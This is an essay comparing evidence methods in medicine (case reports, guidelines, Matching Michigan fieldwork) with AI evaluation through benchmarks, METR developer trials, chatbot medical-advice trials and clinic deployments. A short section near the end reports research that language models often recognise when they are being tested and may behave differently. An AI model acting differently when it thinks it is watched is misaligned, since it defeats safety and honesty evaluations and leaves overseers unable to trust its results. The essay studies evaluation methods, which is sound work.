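If a drug causes a reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people on the drug has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Even then, the investigators would probably have only one, and little reason to blame the drug.

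Regulators and companies have often withdrawn drugs on the basis of anecdotal reports alone. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) found that such reports were the supporting evidence for 72% of the withdrawals they studied between 1953 and 2013. This is strong evidence that reports influence decisions, but it doesn't show that all the decisions were right. Some useful drugs may have been withdrawn because patients happened to fall ill while taking them.

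*Unknown adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reports in a hospital setting* (2023) followed up suspected reactions that nobody had previously linked to the drug. Only 3.7% contributed to a signal, meaning a possible link that regulators consider worth investigating, but follow-up was still worthwhile because it strengthened or ruled out the suspicion in almost a quarter of cases. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (2024) identified 56 newly suspected reactions in the medical literature and checked the later papers that cited those reports. None of the later papers had evaluated any of the suspicions in detail. Most people who publish a suspicion apparently get no answer like the one Lenz gave McBride.

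### Vandenbroucke's opposite rankings

In *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science*, Vandenbroucke (2008) argues that medicine needs the familiar ranking of research methods for evaluating treatments and the reverse ranking for discovery and explanation. The reverse ranking puts case reports and odd findings in existing data first.

The argument depends on how doctors choose whom to treat. They usually treat patients with a worse outlook more intensively, so treated and untreated patients differ from the start, and a fair comparison requires random assignment. Unexpected side effects don't influence that choice. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic to someone who has never taken anything like it can't predict whether that patient will get a rash, so the decision to prescribe is unrelated to the risk of one. Records from ordinary care can then show how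 often rashes occur about as well as a trial could.

Vandenbroucke gives an example from his own research on blood clots, which was designed to measure known risk factors. After the factor V Leiden mutation was discovered, his team looked through the data again and noticed that the few patients with two copies of it were almost all young women on the contraceptive pill. The combination turned out to be far more dangerous than either the mutation or the pill alone. The team would have missed this if they had run only the analyses they had planned.

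Vandenbroucke himself describes a serious objection that researchers who evaluate treatments have to this way of working. People who keep changing the hypothesis and the analysis will eventually find something that fits, and they can always think of an explanation for it. The public then gets a health scare, and other scientists waste money following up the finding.

His answer is partly about prior odds, meaning how likely a hypothesis was before anyone tested it. Suppose a study detects a real effect 80% of the time and wrongly reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time. If a proportion $\pi$ of the hypotheses are true, the share of positive results that are correct is

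$$\frac{0.8\pi}{0.8\pi + 0.05(1-\pi)}.$$

Researchers generally start a trial when the treatment has about an even chance of working, and at those odds about 94% of positive results are correct. Someone scanning the genome for a cause of disease might start with odds of one in 100,000, and then only about one positive result in 6,000 is correct. Vandenbroucke suspects that trials owe some of their reputation to their higher starting odds. He also wants researchers to check surprising findings with studies of a different design, since repeating the same study may only repeat its bias.

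He doesn't defend all observational research. He would not believe a simple comparison of death rates between vegetarians and other people, because the two groups also differ in education, income and habits. CAST seems to merit similar caution. The harm was unexpected, but it was also what doctors were trying to prevent, and the patients they worried about most were probably the most likely both to get the drugs and to die. His case for observational studies of side effects is much stronger for rashes and missing limbs than for deaths from the disease being treated.

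Neither list includes ethnography. It fits best near the top of the ranking for discovery, because an observer can notice things nobody planned to measure.

### What doctors did with their guidelines

By the late 1990s British doctors were receiving many guidelines based on trials, and researchers wanted to know why doctors so often failed to follow them. For *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed "mindlines?"* (2004), John Gabbay, a professor of public health, and Andrée le May, a reader in nursing, went to see how doctors and nurses used evidence.

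They spent two years, on and off, at a well-regarded rural practice in the south of England, which they called Lawndale. They studied its nine doctors, three nurses, office staff and a phlebotomist, who took blood samples. They watched ten of the doctors' consulting sessions and four of the nurses', joined six rounds of home visits, and attended dozens of meetings and coffee breaks. After a consultation they often asked the clinician why he or she had acted in a particular way. They copied statements from their notes onto about 500 sticky notes, grouped these into themes, and revised their account when incidents didn't fit it. They then checked the account at an inner-city practice in the north.

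Gabbay and le May never saw anyone search and appraise the literature as the 1992 manifesto for evidence-based medicine had recommended. They also never saw anyone read a guideline while treating a patient, except to point at a laminated one on the wall to explain something. The practice had a sophisticated computer system with expert advice on it, but the doctors estimated that they used such facilities less than once a week, mostly to print information for patients.

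They relied instead on what Gabbay and le May called mindlines, which are "collectively reinforced, internalised tacit guidelines". A doctor builds them from training, experience, brief reading and conversations with trusted colleagues, and adjusts them when a respected colleague does something differently. A patient's history and wishes can change how the doctor applies them.

Research did reach the practice, but indirectly. The doctor who wrote its protocol for heart failure relied largely on the local hospital's guidelines, because a respected cardiologist had led the team that wrote them and she assumed the team had "drawn upon all the evidence". She also used two published guidelines and her own experience. Her colleagues argued hard about whether the protocol was practical and how it would affect their pay, but rarely about the science, which they trusted someone else to have checked.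 Some had assumed she was using the national framework for heart disease, and weren't troubled to learn that she hadn't.

A survey of which guidelines doctors had read would probably have missed this, since the Lawndale doctors did leaf through them in their spare time. Given this finding, someone who wants to change what doctors do should probably win over the colleagues those doctors trust before sending another document. But Gabbay and le May didn't measure whether patients did well, so their study can't show whether mindlines lead to better care than guidelines. Their evidence also comes mainly from one practice, and they knew of others where doctors consulted online sources more or hardly spoke to each other.

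*10 years of mindlines* (Wieringa and Greenhalgh, 2015) found 340 publications that used the word "mindlines" or cited the original paper. Of these, 133 mainly mentioned the idea in passing, sometimes as an example of bad practice. Another 76 mainly used it to explain what clinicians do, 57 developed the theory, and 28 looked for ways to get good evidence into mindlines. Researchers also extended the idea to patients, who form shared rules from family experience, religion and what they read. Researchers in Ghana called these "clientlines".

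The review also gives an example of harmful mindlines. The study of medical consultations in Tanzania found that clinicians shared three beliefs: malaria is easier to diagnose than the alternatives, it is a more acceptable diagnosis, and missing a case is indefensible. These beliefs helped explain why they diagnosed malaria far too often. Paul Glasziou, a prominent figure in evidence-based medicine, worried that mindlines could supply "counterfeit evidence". Wieringa and Greenhalgh reply that doctors test mindlines against each other's views and what happens to local patients. Such testing gives some protection against an impractical protocol, but much less against a useless or dangerous drug, as CAST showed.

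### Michigan and its English copy

A central line is a tube into a large vein near the heart. Intensive care units use it to give drugs and monitor patients, but bacteria can enter the blood through it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported a programme to prevent these infections in 103 units, nearly all in Michigan. Staff had to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, cover the patient and themselves with sterile barriers, avoid the groin where possible and remove lines that were no longer needed. They worked from a checklist, and colleagues were supposed to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency.

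The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days, where one catheter-day is one patient with a line for one day. Every team wanted the programme and wanted to choose when to start, so Pronovost and colleagues did not randomise the units. They admitted that this made it hard to be sure of the cause. A later randomised trial elsewhere found that hospitals using the programme improved faster than others, so the effect was probably real.

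From 2009 to 2011, England tried to repeat this success with a programme called Matching Michigan. Its final infection rate was almost the same as in the original study, but its units had joined in four groups at different times, so those that had joined could be compared with those still waiting. The original study had no such comparison. If the programme was responsible, infections should have fallen faster in the units that had joined, but they did not. Each new group started at roughly the rate the previous group had reached, and infections that patients had caught before entering intensive care were also falling.

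| | Michigan | England (adult units) |
|---|---|---|
| Average infections per 1,000 catheter-days at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| At the end | 1.4 | 1.48 |
| Contact between units | Workshops every six months | Two training events per group |
| Who counted infections | Infection-control staff from outside the unit | Each unit decided |
| Comparison | Same units beforehand | Units waiting to join |

Fieldworkers for *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) spent about 910 hours observing 19 units while this was happening, and interviewed 98 staff. Two of the units had not joined the programme. In one of the 17 that had, staff said the programme had transformed their care. Staff in five said it had boosted work already under way, and those in the other 11 gave it little credit for anything except a new system for collecting data.

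The fieldwork offers a good explanation. In Michigan the checklist had been new, but the English health department had been promoting nearly the same procedures since 2007. One consultant thought the programme added only "wearing a hat". Many staff saw it as another government order, and in one unit somebody had crossed out the title on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan". The two units outside the programme were also using the procedures, so they differed less from the units that joined than was assumed in the design.

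Observers also found that only eight of the 17 units understood that staff were meant to use the checklist while inserting the line, and only two did so consistently. A junior doctor described inserting lines with "just a pair of gloves" because that was how the senior doctor did it. In the transformed unit, by contrast, a consultant asked nurses to watch him insert lines and interrupt if he made a mistake, to show junior doctors that the rules applied to everyone.

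### What the units were counting

The same team studied how the infection figures were produced (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2012). Drawing on about 855 hours of observation in 17 units, they found that staff applied the definitions differently, although the programme had given every unit the same standard ones.

Part of the trouble was that units could use either of two definitions of an infection (Dixon-Woods, 2013, *What counts?*). A "catheter-related" infection required two blood samples, one from the line and one from elsewhere in the body, that both grew the same organism. Many English laboratories couldn't do the necessary tests. Most reported infections were instead "catheter-associated", which required only one sample and a doctor's judgement about the source. Doctors also differed in how readily they sent samples. Outside reviewers who checked 17 units agreed with the local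 verdict in 94% of the cases they examined. But those units took from about 5 to 40 blood cultures per 100 patient-days, and a unit that rarely tests for infections will find fewer of them.

Units also disagreed about which patients to include. Some left out people who had a line for only a few hours after heart surgery, because their risk was low. Others left out unusual patients, such as those with several lines after complex operations. Suppose a unit has 3 infections in 1,500 catheter-days, a rate of 2.0 per 1,000. With no change in care, the rate rises to 2.5 if the unit leaves out 300 days from low-risk patients with no infections, or falls to about 1.4 if it instead leaves out one complicated patient who had a line for 30 days and an infection.

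The observers found little or no cheating, which policymakers had tended to suspect when figures looked odd, and described the variation as "artless rather than artful". Punishing dishonesty won't help staff who are honestly counting different things. The Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013) advised policymakers to be cautious about attaching rewards and penalties to such figures. The differences in counting also make the near-identical final rates in Michigan and England less meaningful than they look.

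This is the medical example most relevant to benchmarks. A trial analyst could not have detected the problem from the monthly totals, but an observer in the unit could watch a doctor decide whether to send a blood sample.

### Joining fieldwork to a trial

A process evaluation is a study run alongside a trial to learn how an intervention was carried out and why it did or did not work. The trial compares outcomes, while researchers doing the process evaluation record what staff received and did, how they responded, and what else was happening at each site. Matching Michigan was not randomised, but its fieldwork shows how the two kinds of study work together.

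When a trial finds no benefit, the idea may be wrong, staff may not have carried it out, or the comparison group may already have been doing the same thing. These causes produce similar outcome figures but call for different responses. In Matching Michigan, the observers found that the comparison units were already using the procedures and that many participating units ignored much of the rest of the programme. Concluding that clean technique doesn't prevent infections would therefore have been a mistake.

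Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2011) had earlier proposed six mechanisms to explain Michigan's success, including pressure to conform with other units and the sense of belonging to a movement. They worked these out after the results were known, when reasons for a success are easy to find, and warned that such a theory was "not a substitute for concurrent evaluative fieldwork". In England the fieldworkers could look for the six mechanisms as events unfolded, and they found little sign of them. This fits the theory, since the English programme added little, but it doesn't confirm it, because the mechanisms might also have been absent in Michigan, where nobody had made the same observations.

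The researchers chose their units to vary in size, location and type of patient, and actively looked for cases that contradicted their ideas. But one of the four authors, Julian Bion, had helped lead the programme, and most of the people interviewed were senior staff. *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns* (2017), which uses the same fieldwork, lists 34 consultants and 28 senior nurses among the 98 people interviewed, but only 8 staff nurses.

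The researchers sorted units into transformed, boosted and low-impact by how much credit staff gave the programme, and staff could be mistaken about its effect. They might not have noticed an improvement the programme caused, or might have credited it with one that would have happened anyway. In the transformed unit, infections fell from a high rate to zero, and staff were sure the programme was the reason. They may have been right, but infections were also falling in units that had yet to join, and in any given month almost two-thirds of the units in the programme reported no infections.

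## What AI benchmarks and controlled user studies measure

The fieldworkers who observed Matching Michigan had a puzzling result to explain only because someone had compared the units that had joined the program with those still waiting to join. Researchers can often make such comparisons for AI systems quickly and cheaply, and fieldwork cannot replace them.

### The case for controlled tests

Benchmark scores are easy to compare because every model gets the same tasks and the same marking. The Remote Labor Index, for example, consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well. When the benchmark came out, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital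 Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. An observer who visited three firms, each using a different model, couldn't have produced that ranking, because the firms would also differ in their staff and work. The rise from 2.5% is harder to interpret, since the newer models also had better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps.

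Benchmarks are also easy to repeat. If the supplier updates the chatbot on the nurse's ward, the hospital can run the same test cases overnight and check whether its drafts have got worse. An ethnographer who observed the ward in March can go back in April, but the patients will be different and the chatbot may have changed.

Trials take longer, but they can show that a tool caused a change in real care. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists working with AI. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer.

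To calculate those percentages, the researchers had to wait and count the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may be slow-growing ones that would never have harmed anyone, so a clear fall in cancers between screenings would be better evidence that women benefit than a rise in cancers found at screening.

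An observer in the reading room could not have established any of this, because a radiologist finds only a few cancers in every thousand women screened and cannot know how many of them he would have missed without the AI.

### What a passing score leaves out

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, has 500 problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. For each problem, a model writes a change meant to fix it, and automated tests check the change.

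A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, apply a stricter standard. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests (METR, 2026). Some of these changes broke other code or didn't properly fix the problem, while others worked but didn't follow the project's coding style standards.

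Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either. When METR showed them human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. After this correction, the models still scored an average of about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests.

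METR notes that the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again, and that better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The result is a reason not to read a score of 60% as "solves 60% of real problems", but models with higher scores may still be better.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works just as well. METR checked a small sample and found this in only one of 27 problems, so leniency was the bigger fault in its study.

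According to Schwartz and colleagues, a score can also mislead when benchmark questions leak into training data, when developers tune a model to do well on a leaderboard at the expense of everything else, or when further gains on the benchmark no longer reflect real improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

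One remedy is to build tests from real work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks that its own staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A test like this doesn't need an ethnographer, but it does need someone who knows what good work looks like in that office.

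### Chatbots in the hands of the public

Raman and colleagues illustrate poor external validity with a randomised trial in which models named the right condition 95% of the time alone and 34% of the time with users. Bean, Payne and colleagues report the trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best response, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

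The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned each to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which produced 600 answers per group.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
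| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the best response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In each of the three chatbot groups, at most 34.5% of users' final answers included a relevant condition. About a quarter of the models' success was lost because the relevant condition never came up in the conversation, and about another third because users left it out of their answers. People without a chatbot did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. They were about as good as chatbot users at choosing a response, and participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time.

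To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out important information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, a chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Users also had trouble sorting good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the users' final lists were hardly better, at 38.7%.

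Bean and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores could predict how well users would do with a model. They used 236 questions on the relevant conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and found that the models' scores were almost useless for this. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the users with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had difficulty with different scenarios.

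The trial also has weaknesses. The researchers paid participants £2.25 to imagine being ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might panic. They collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now badly out of date. Newer models would probably do better on the exam questions, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether users would benefit.

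Chatbots might do better if they asked users questions. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and Bean and colleagues expect that chatbots for the public will need similar interviewing skills.

A capable model doesn't always help professionals either. Bean and colleagues mention a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone either way. In the Swedish trial, radiologists with AI did better than the usual pairs of radiologists. The benefit evidently depends on how a hospital divides the work, which is one reason to test whole working arrangements in trials and to observe how people carry them out.

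### Immediate outputs and later effects

Schwartz and colleagues call an AI system's immediate outputs its first-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it its second-order effects, and broader changes in society its third-order effects. On the nurse's ward, first-order effects include whether the draft contains the right dose, and second-order effects include whether nurses still check doses themselves after a year of reading drafts.

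In Schwartz and colleagues' scheme, benchmarks measure only first-order effects, such as how often a system gives an accurate answer. They cannot show whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work. To measure that, Schwartz and colleagues want methods that study people using the technology, including field testing in ordinary conditions.

The scheme separates benchmarks from other methods more clearly than it separates trials from fieldwork. Bean and colleagues measured what people decided after one conversation, which goes a step beyond measuring the chatbot's output. The Swedish researchers followed women for long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. A trial can measure a second-order effect well if someone has thought of it beforehand and can wait for it to appear. But if nobody on the research team suspects that nurses will stop checking doses, the trial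 probably won't measure whether they do. Spending a month on the ward might lead the team to suspect it.

### Who chooses the task

Most user studies give everyone the same task. In 2024, for example, Google randomly assigned 96 of its software engineers to do the same complex programming task with or without three AI features. Paradis, Grey and colleagues estimated in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. They warned that the result might not apply to other tools or work.

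In *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, Doshi-Velez and Glassman object to assigned tasks as well as to benchmarks. People ask language models to do more things than any set of test cases can cover. Whether an answer is good also depends on who is asking and why. One doctor may want a summary of a patient's history to look for chronic conditions, and another may want one to check whether a new drug would be dangerous. A summary that is excellent for the first doctor could leave out what the second needs.

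They conclude that tests before release can only identify likely failures. A model that summarises a few patients' notes badly will probably do badly on the ward, but doing well on those notes doesn't rule out failure there. Where personal context matters most, they think the best evaluation comes from users judging the output during their own work, with designers making this as safe as possible. For example, a system that writes summaries could also describe what it left out, since a reader can easily ignore an irrelevant sentence but can't notice a missing one.

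Their point about assigned tasks seems right, but users sometimes misjudge what a tool does for them. The best evidence of this comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial that let people choose their own tasks.

METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did the researchers randomly decide, job by job, whether the programmer could use AI. They ended up with 246 completed jobs and measured

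$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1.$$

A negative $S$ would mean that AI saved time. The programmers expected about −0.24, economics experts expected −0.39, and machine learning experts expected −0.38. The result was +0.19, so a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The raw averages differed more, by 34%, but chance had put slightly harder jobs in the AI group, and the researchers corrected for this using the programmers' own forecasts.

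After the study, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, when it had actually slowed them down. They made this mistake even though they had used the tools for many hours on work they knew extremely well. An ethnographer who relied on their accounts would have reached the same wrong conclusion.

To find out why AI had slowed the programmers down, the researchers also recorded their screens and labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. The researchers also interviewed the programmers, collected their notes and sorted these into themes, much as an ethnographer would. Of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, they found evidence for five, including that the programmers had trusted AI too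 much and that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that a project's long-standing contributors had. This report calls that kind of knowledge practitioner knowledge.

This part of the study works like a process evaluation, and it is much weaker than the main result. The researchers say they had too few jobs to test the explanations properly and often asked leading questions. They also stress that the slowdown may not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code.

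### When people refuse to go without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust these results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

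The true saving was probably larger. Many programmers now refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay to $50 an hour probably deterred some too. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said that working without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

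A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if participants keep out the jobs it helps with most. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them but cuts the other three to two hours each, so it saves 24 hours out of 100. If he keeps those three jobs out of the trial, the researchers will find that AI saves him no time.

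Some of this had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant writes that he didn't submit jobs that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. He also left out large, open-ended jobs because they were hard to describe neatly. The 19% slowdown may therefore be too pessimistic an estimate for all of these programmers' work, though it could still be right for the jobs they submitted.

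METR (2026) reports other difficulties with the second trial. One programmer completed none of the jobs he had to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long a single job had taken.

The Medical Research Council could justify withholding streptomycin in the 1940s partly because the drug was scarce. That justification doesn't apply to coding assistants, which are widely available, and researchers can't easily take them away from people who have come to depend on them.

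METR has tried other methods, each with a drawback. It surveyed people about their own productivity, and the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, possibly because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

METR has also gone back to assigned tasks. In a pilot study described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster and were randomly assigned to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone had an AI model, nobody had a reason to refuse. But the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with having none, and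 Doshi-Velez and Glassman's objection to assigned tasks fully applies to it.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, because its replies depend on the text it receives and test questions often look different from ordinary requests. Test questions tend to be tidier and more complete, and those designed to elicit bad behaviour can be quite contrived. Drug trials have a similar problem with their participants, who may behave differently because they know they are in a trial, but not with the drug itself.

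Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model would give the test transcript the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

A model that recognises a test may act differently, in which case its score will be a poor guide to what it does on the ward. This is probably a bigger worry for tests of honesty or safety than for tests of whether a model can copy a dose correctly. In a drug trial, a placebo gives the comparison group the same expectations as the treated group. That doesn't help here, because the model is the treatment, and it may itself be reacting to the test.

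### The missing trials

Remarkably few controlled experiments of the most relevant kind have tested language models in medicine, although the comparison with medicine suggests that AI evaluation has relied too heavily on controlled experiments. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 set models exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and only 1,048 used data from real patients. Just 19 of the studies with real patient data, or about one in 240 of all the studies, were prospective randomised trials, which follow people forward from the moment of assignment.

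At least a quarter of the other studies also had samples of fewer than 30. Models did better than people in 33% of the direct comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was.

Chen and colleagues used language models to help sort the papers they counted, so some may be in the wrong group. The 19 wouldn't include randomised studies with invented scenarios, such as Bean's, or the Swedish trial, whose AI reads images. The proportion of studies with real patient data may be rising. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites an earlier review of 519 studies in which it was 5%, compared with 23% in Chen's, although the two reviews may have counted differently.

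Even if the true number of trials were several times higher, it would be tiny compared with the number of exam results. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pools studies of clinicians working with language models and describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain. It calls for trials that run at several hospitals within real working routines and give priority to safety and errors.

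Trials are still rare in medical AI, where most evaluation is closer to the laboratory work that comes before them. The comparison with medicine therefore needs adjusting, because critics of evidence-based medicine complain that trials pushed aside what practitioners knew. Drug companies ran trials because the 1962 law required them to, while developers of general-purpose chatbots have no similar duty to prove that their products help anyone.

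Some of the gaps that people attribute to a lack of fieldwork may come from a lack of trials. Bean and colleagues found, without observing anyone at home, that users leave out symptoms and pass over good advice. A hospital that wants to know whether a nurse's chatbot reduces medication errors should run a trial, because observing the ward can't answer that question, however long it lasts.

But researchers may not always be able to run the trial they want. Several teams ran randomised trials in software engineering, but within about a year enough programmers were refusing to work without AI, or withholding tasks, that METR no longer trusted its results. If nurses become equally attached to their chatbots, hospitals that haven't yet run a trial may find it hard to start one. They would then have to rely more on weaker comparisons, such as introducing the chatbot ward by ward, and on field studies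 of clinical AI to help interpret those comparisons.

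## What observers find where AI is in ordinary use

Anthropologists were studying medical AI decades before hospitals had chatbots. Diana Forsythe, who died in 1997, did fieldwork among the builders of expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying rules. In the essays collected in *Studying Those Who Study Us*, she asked what these builders assumed about users and knowledge. Engineers usually got the rules by interviewing a specialist, so they missed much of what the specialist did without thinking and could not put into words.

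In one essay, Forsythe describes a program that explained migraine to patients. Its developers wanted to help patients, but she argued that they had built in doctors' assumptions about what patients needed to know. Testing the program's medical facts wouldn't have revealed this, because a correct explanation can still fail to answer the question a frightened patient most wants to ask.

Engineers no longer write most AI systems as rules, and language models learn specialists' knowledge from text. That leaves a similar gap, since specialists don't write down everything they do either. Forsythe is best known for observing people who built software, and later fieldworkers observed people using it in clinics.

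### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and a result could take ten weeks. Google had an AI system that could in principle give a result in ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

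*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports what happened when nurses at 11 clinics used the system. Over eight months, the researchers visited the clinics regularly, interviewed the nurses and watched them screen patients.

Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images for falling below its quality threshold. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted. The system also needed an internet connection, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited her clinic to screening ten patients in two hours. But the researchers also met a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and became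 "unstoppable" with the tool.

A benchmark could have revealed the rejections if its photographs had come from clinics like these and its score had counted rejections. If a system correctly reads 95% of the photographs it accepts but rejects 20% of all photographs, it gives a correct reading for only 76%. The benchmark still couldn't have shown how much trouble a rejection caused a patient who had no car or couldn't easily take another day off work.

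The visits also changed a study of the system's performance that was running in the same clinics. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that the team stopped referring every patient with a rejected photograph. Instead, eye specialists reviewed the photograph alongside the patient's records and decided whether the trip was necessary. A process evaluation is meant to produce this kind of correction, though the correction usually comes after the trial has finished.

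Someone who had read only the fieldwork might have dismissed the system too early, because later results were good. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists who checked the same photographs. Google has since licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand.

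Ungradable photographs remained a problem, however. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of patients from 45 sites after the system had screened 600,000 people. The system was again very accurate, catching 97% of severe cases, but about 13% of the 4,537 patients had no gradable photograph. A journal comment on the Thai results, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), said that slow internet and camera trouble still had no validated solutions.

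### The nurses behind a sepsis alert

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours, and no single test confirms that it has started. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built Sepsis Watch, a system that estimates each patient's risk from the hospital's records. For *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, Elish (2018) spent about 15 hours observing in the emergency department and a cardiac intensive care unit before the hospital fully introduced the system, and about 20 hours interviewing staff.

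An emergency doctor told Elish that "'I just know' isn't good enough as a diagnostic tool". The doctor had some reason to distrust tacit knowledge, since delay can be fatal. Clinicians also worried about alarm fatigue, because nurses had dismissed 63.4% of the alerts from an earlier warning system. Elish found that statistics convinced hospital administrators, while front-line clinicians were more convinced by particular cases and what had happened to the patients.

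In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins observed the system as it was put into use. PS News (2023) describes the research as a two-year study. A small team of nurses watched the risk scores and passed warnings to the doctors. This reversed the usual order, in which doctors tell nurses which patients to worry about. According to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, some doctors responded with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the system had flagged a patient, the nurse practitioner Dina Sarro had no good answer.

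Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how the nurses worked around this by using what they knew of the emergency team's schedules and taking care in how they presented scores to doctors. Elish and Watkins call this repair work and observe that hospitals often overlook and undervalue it.

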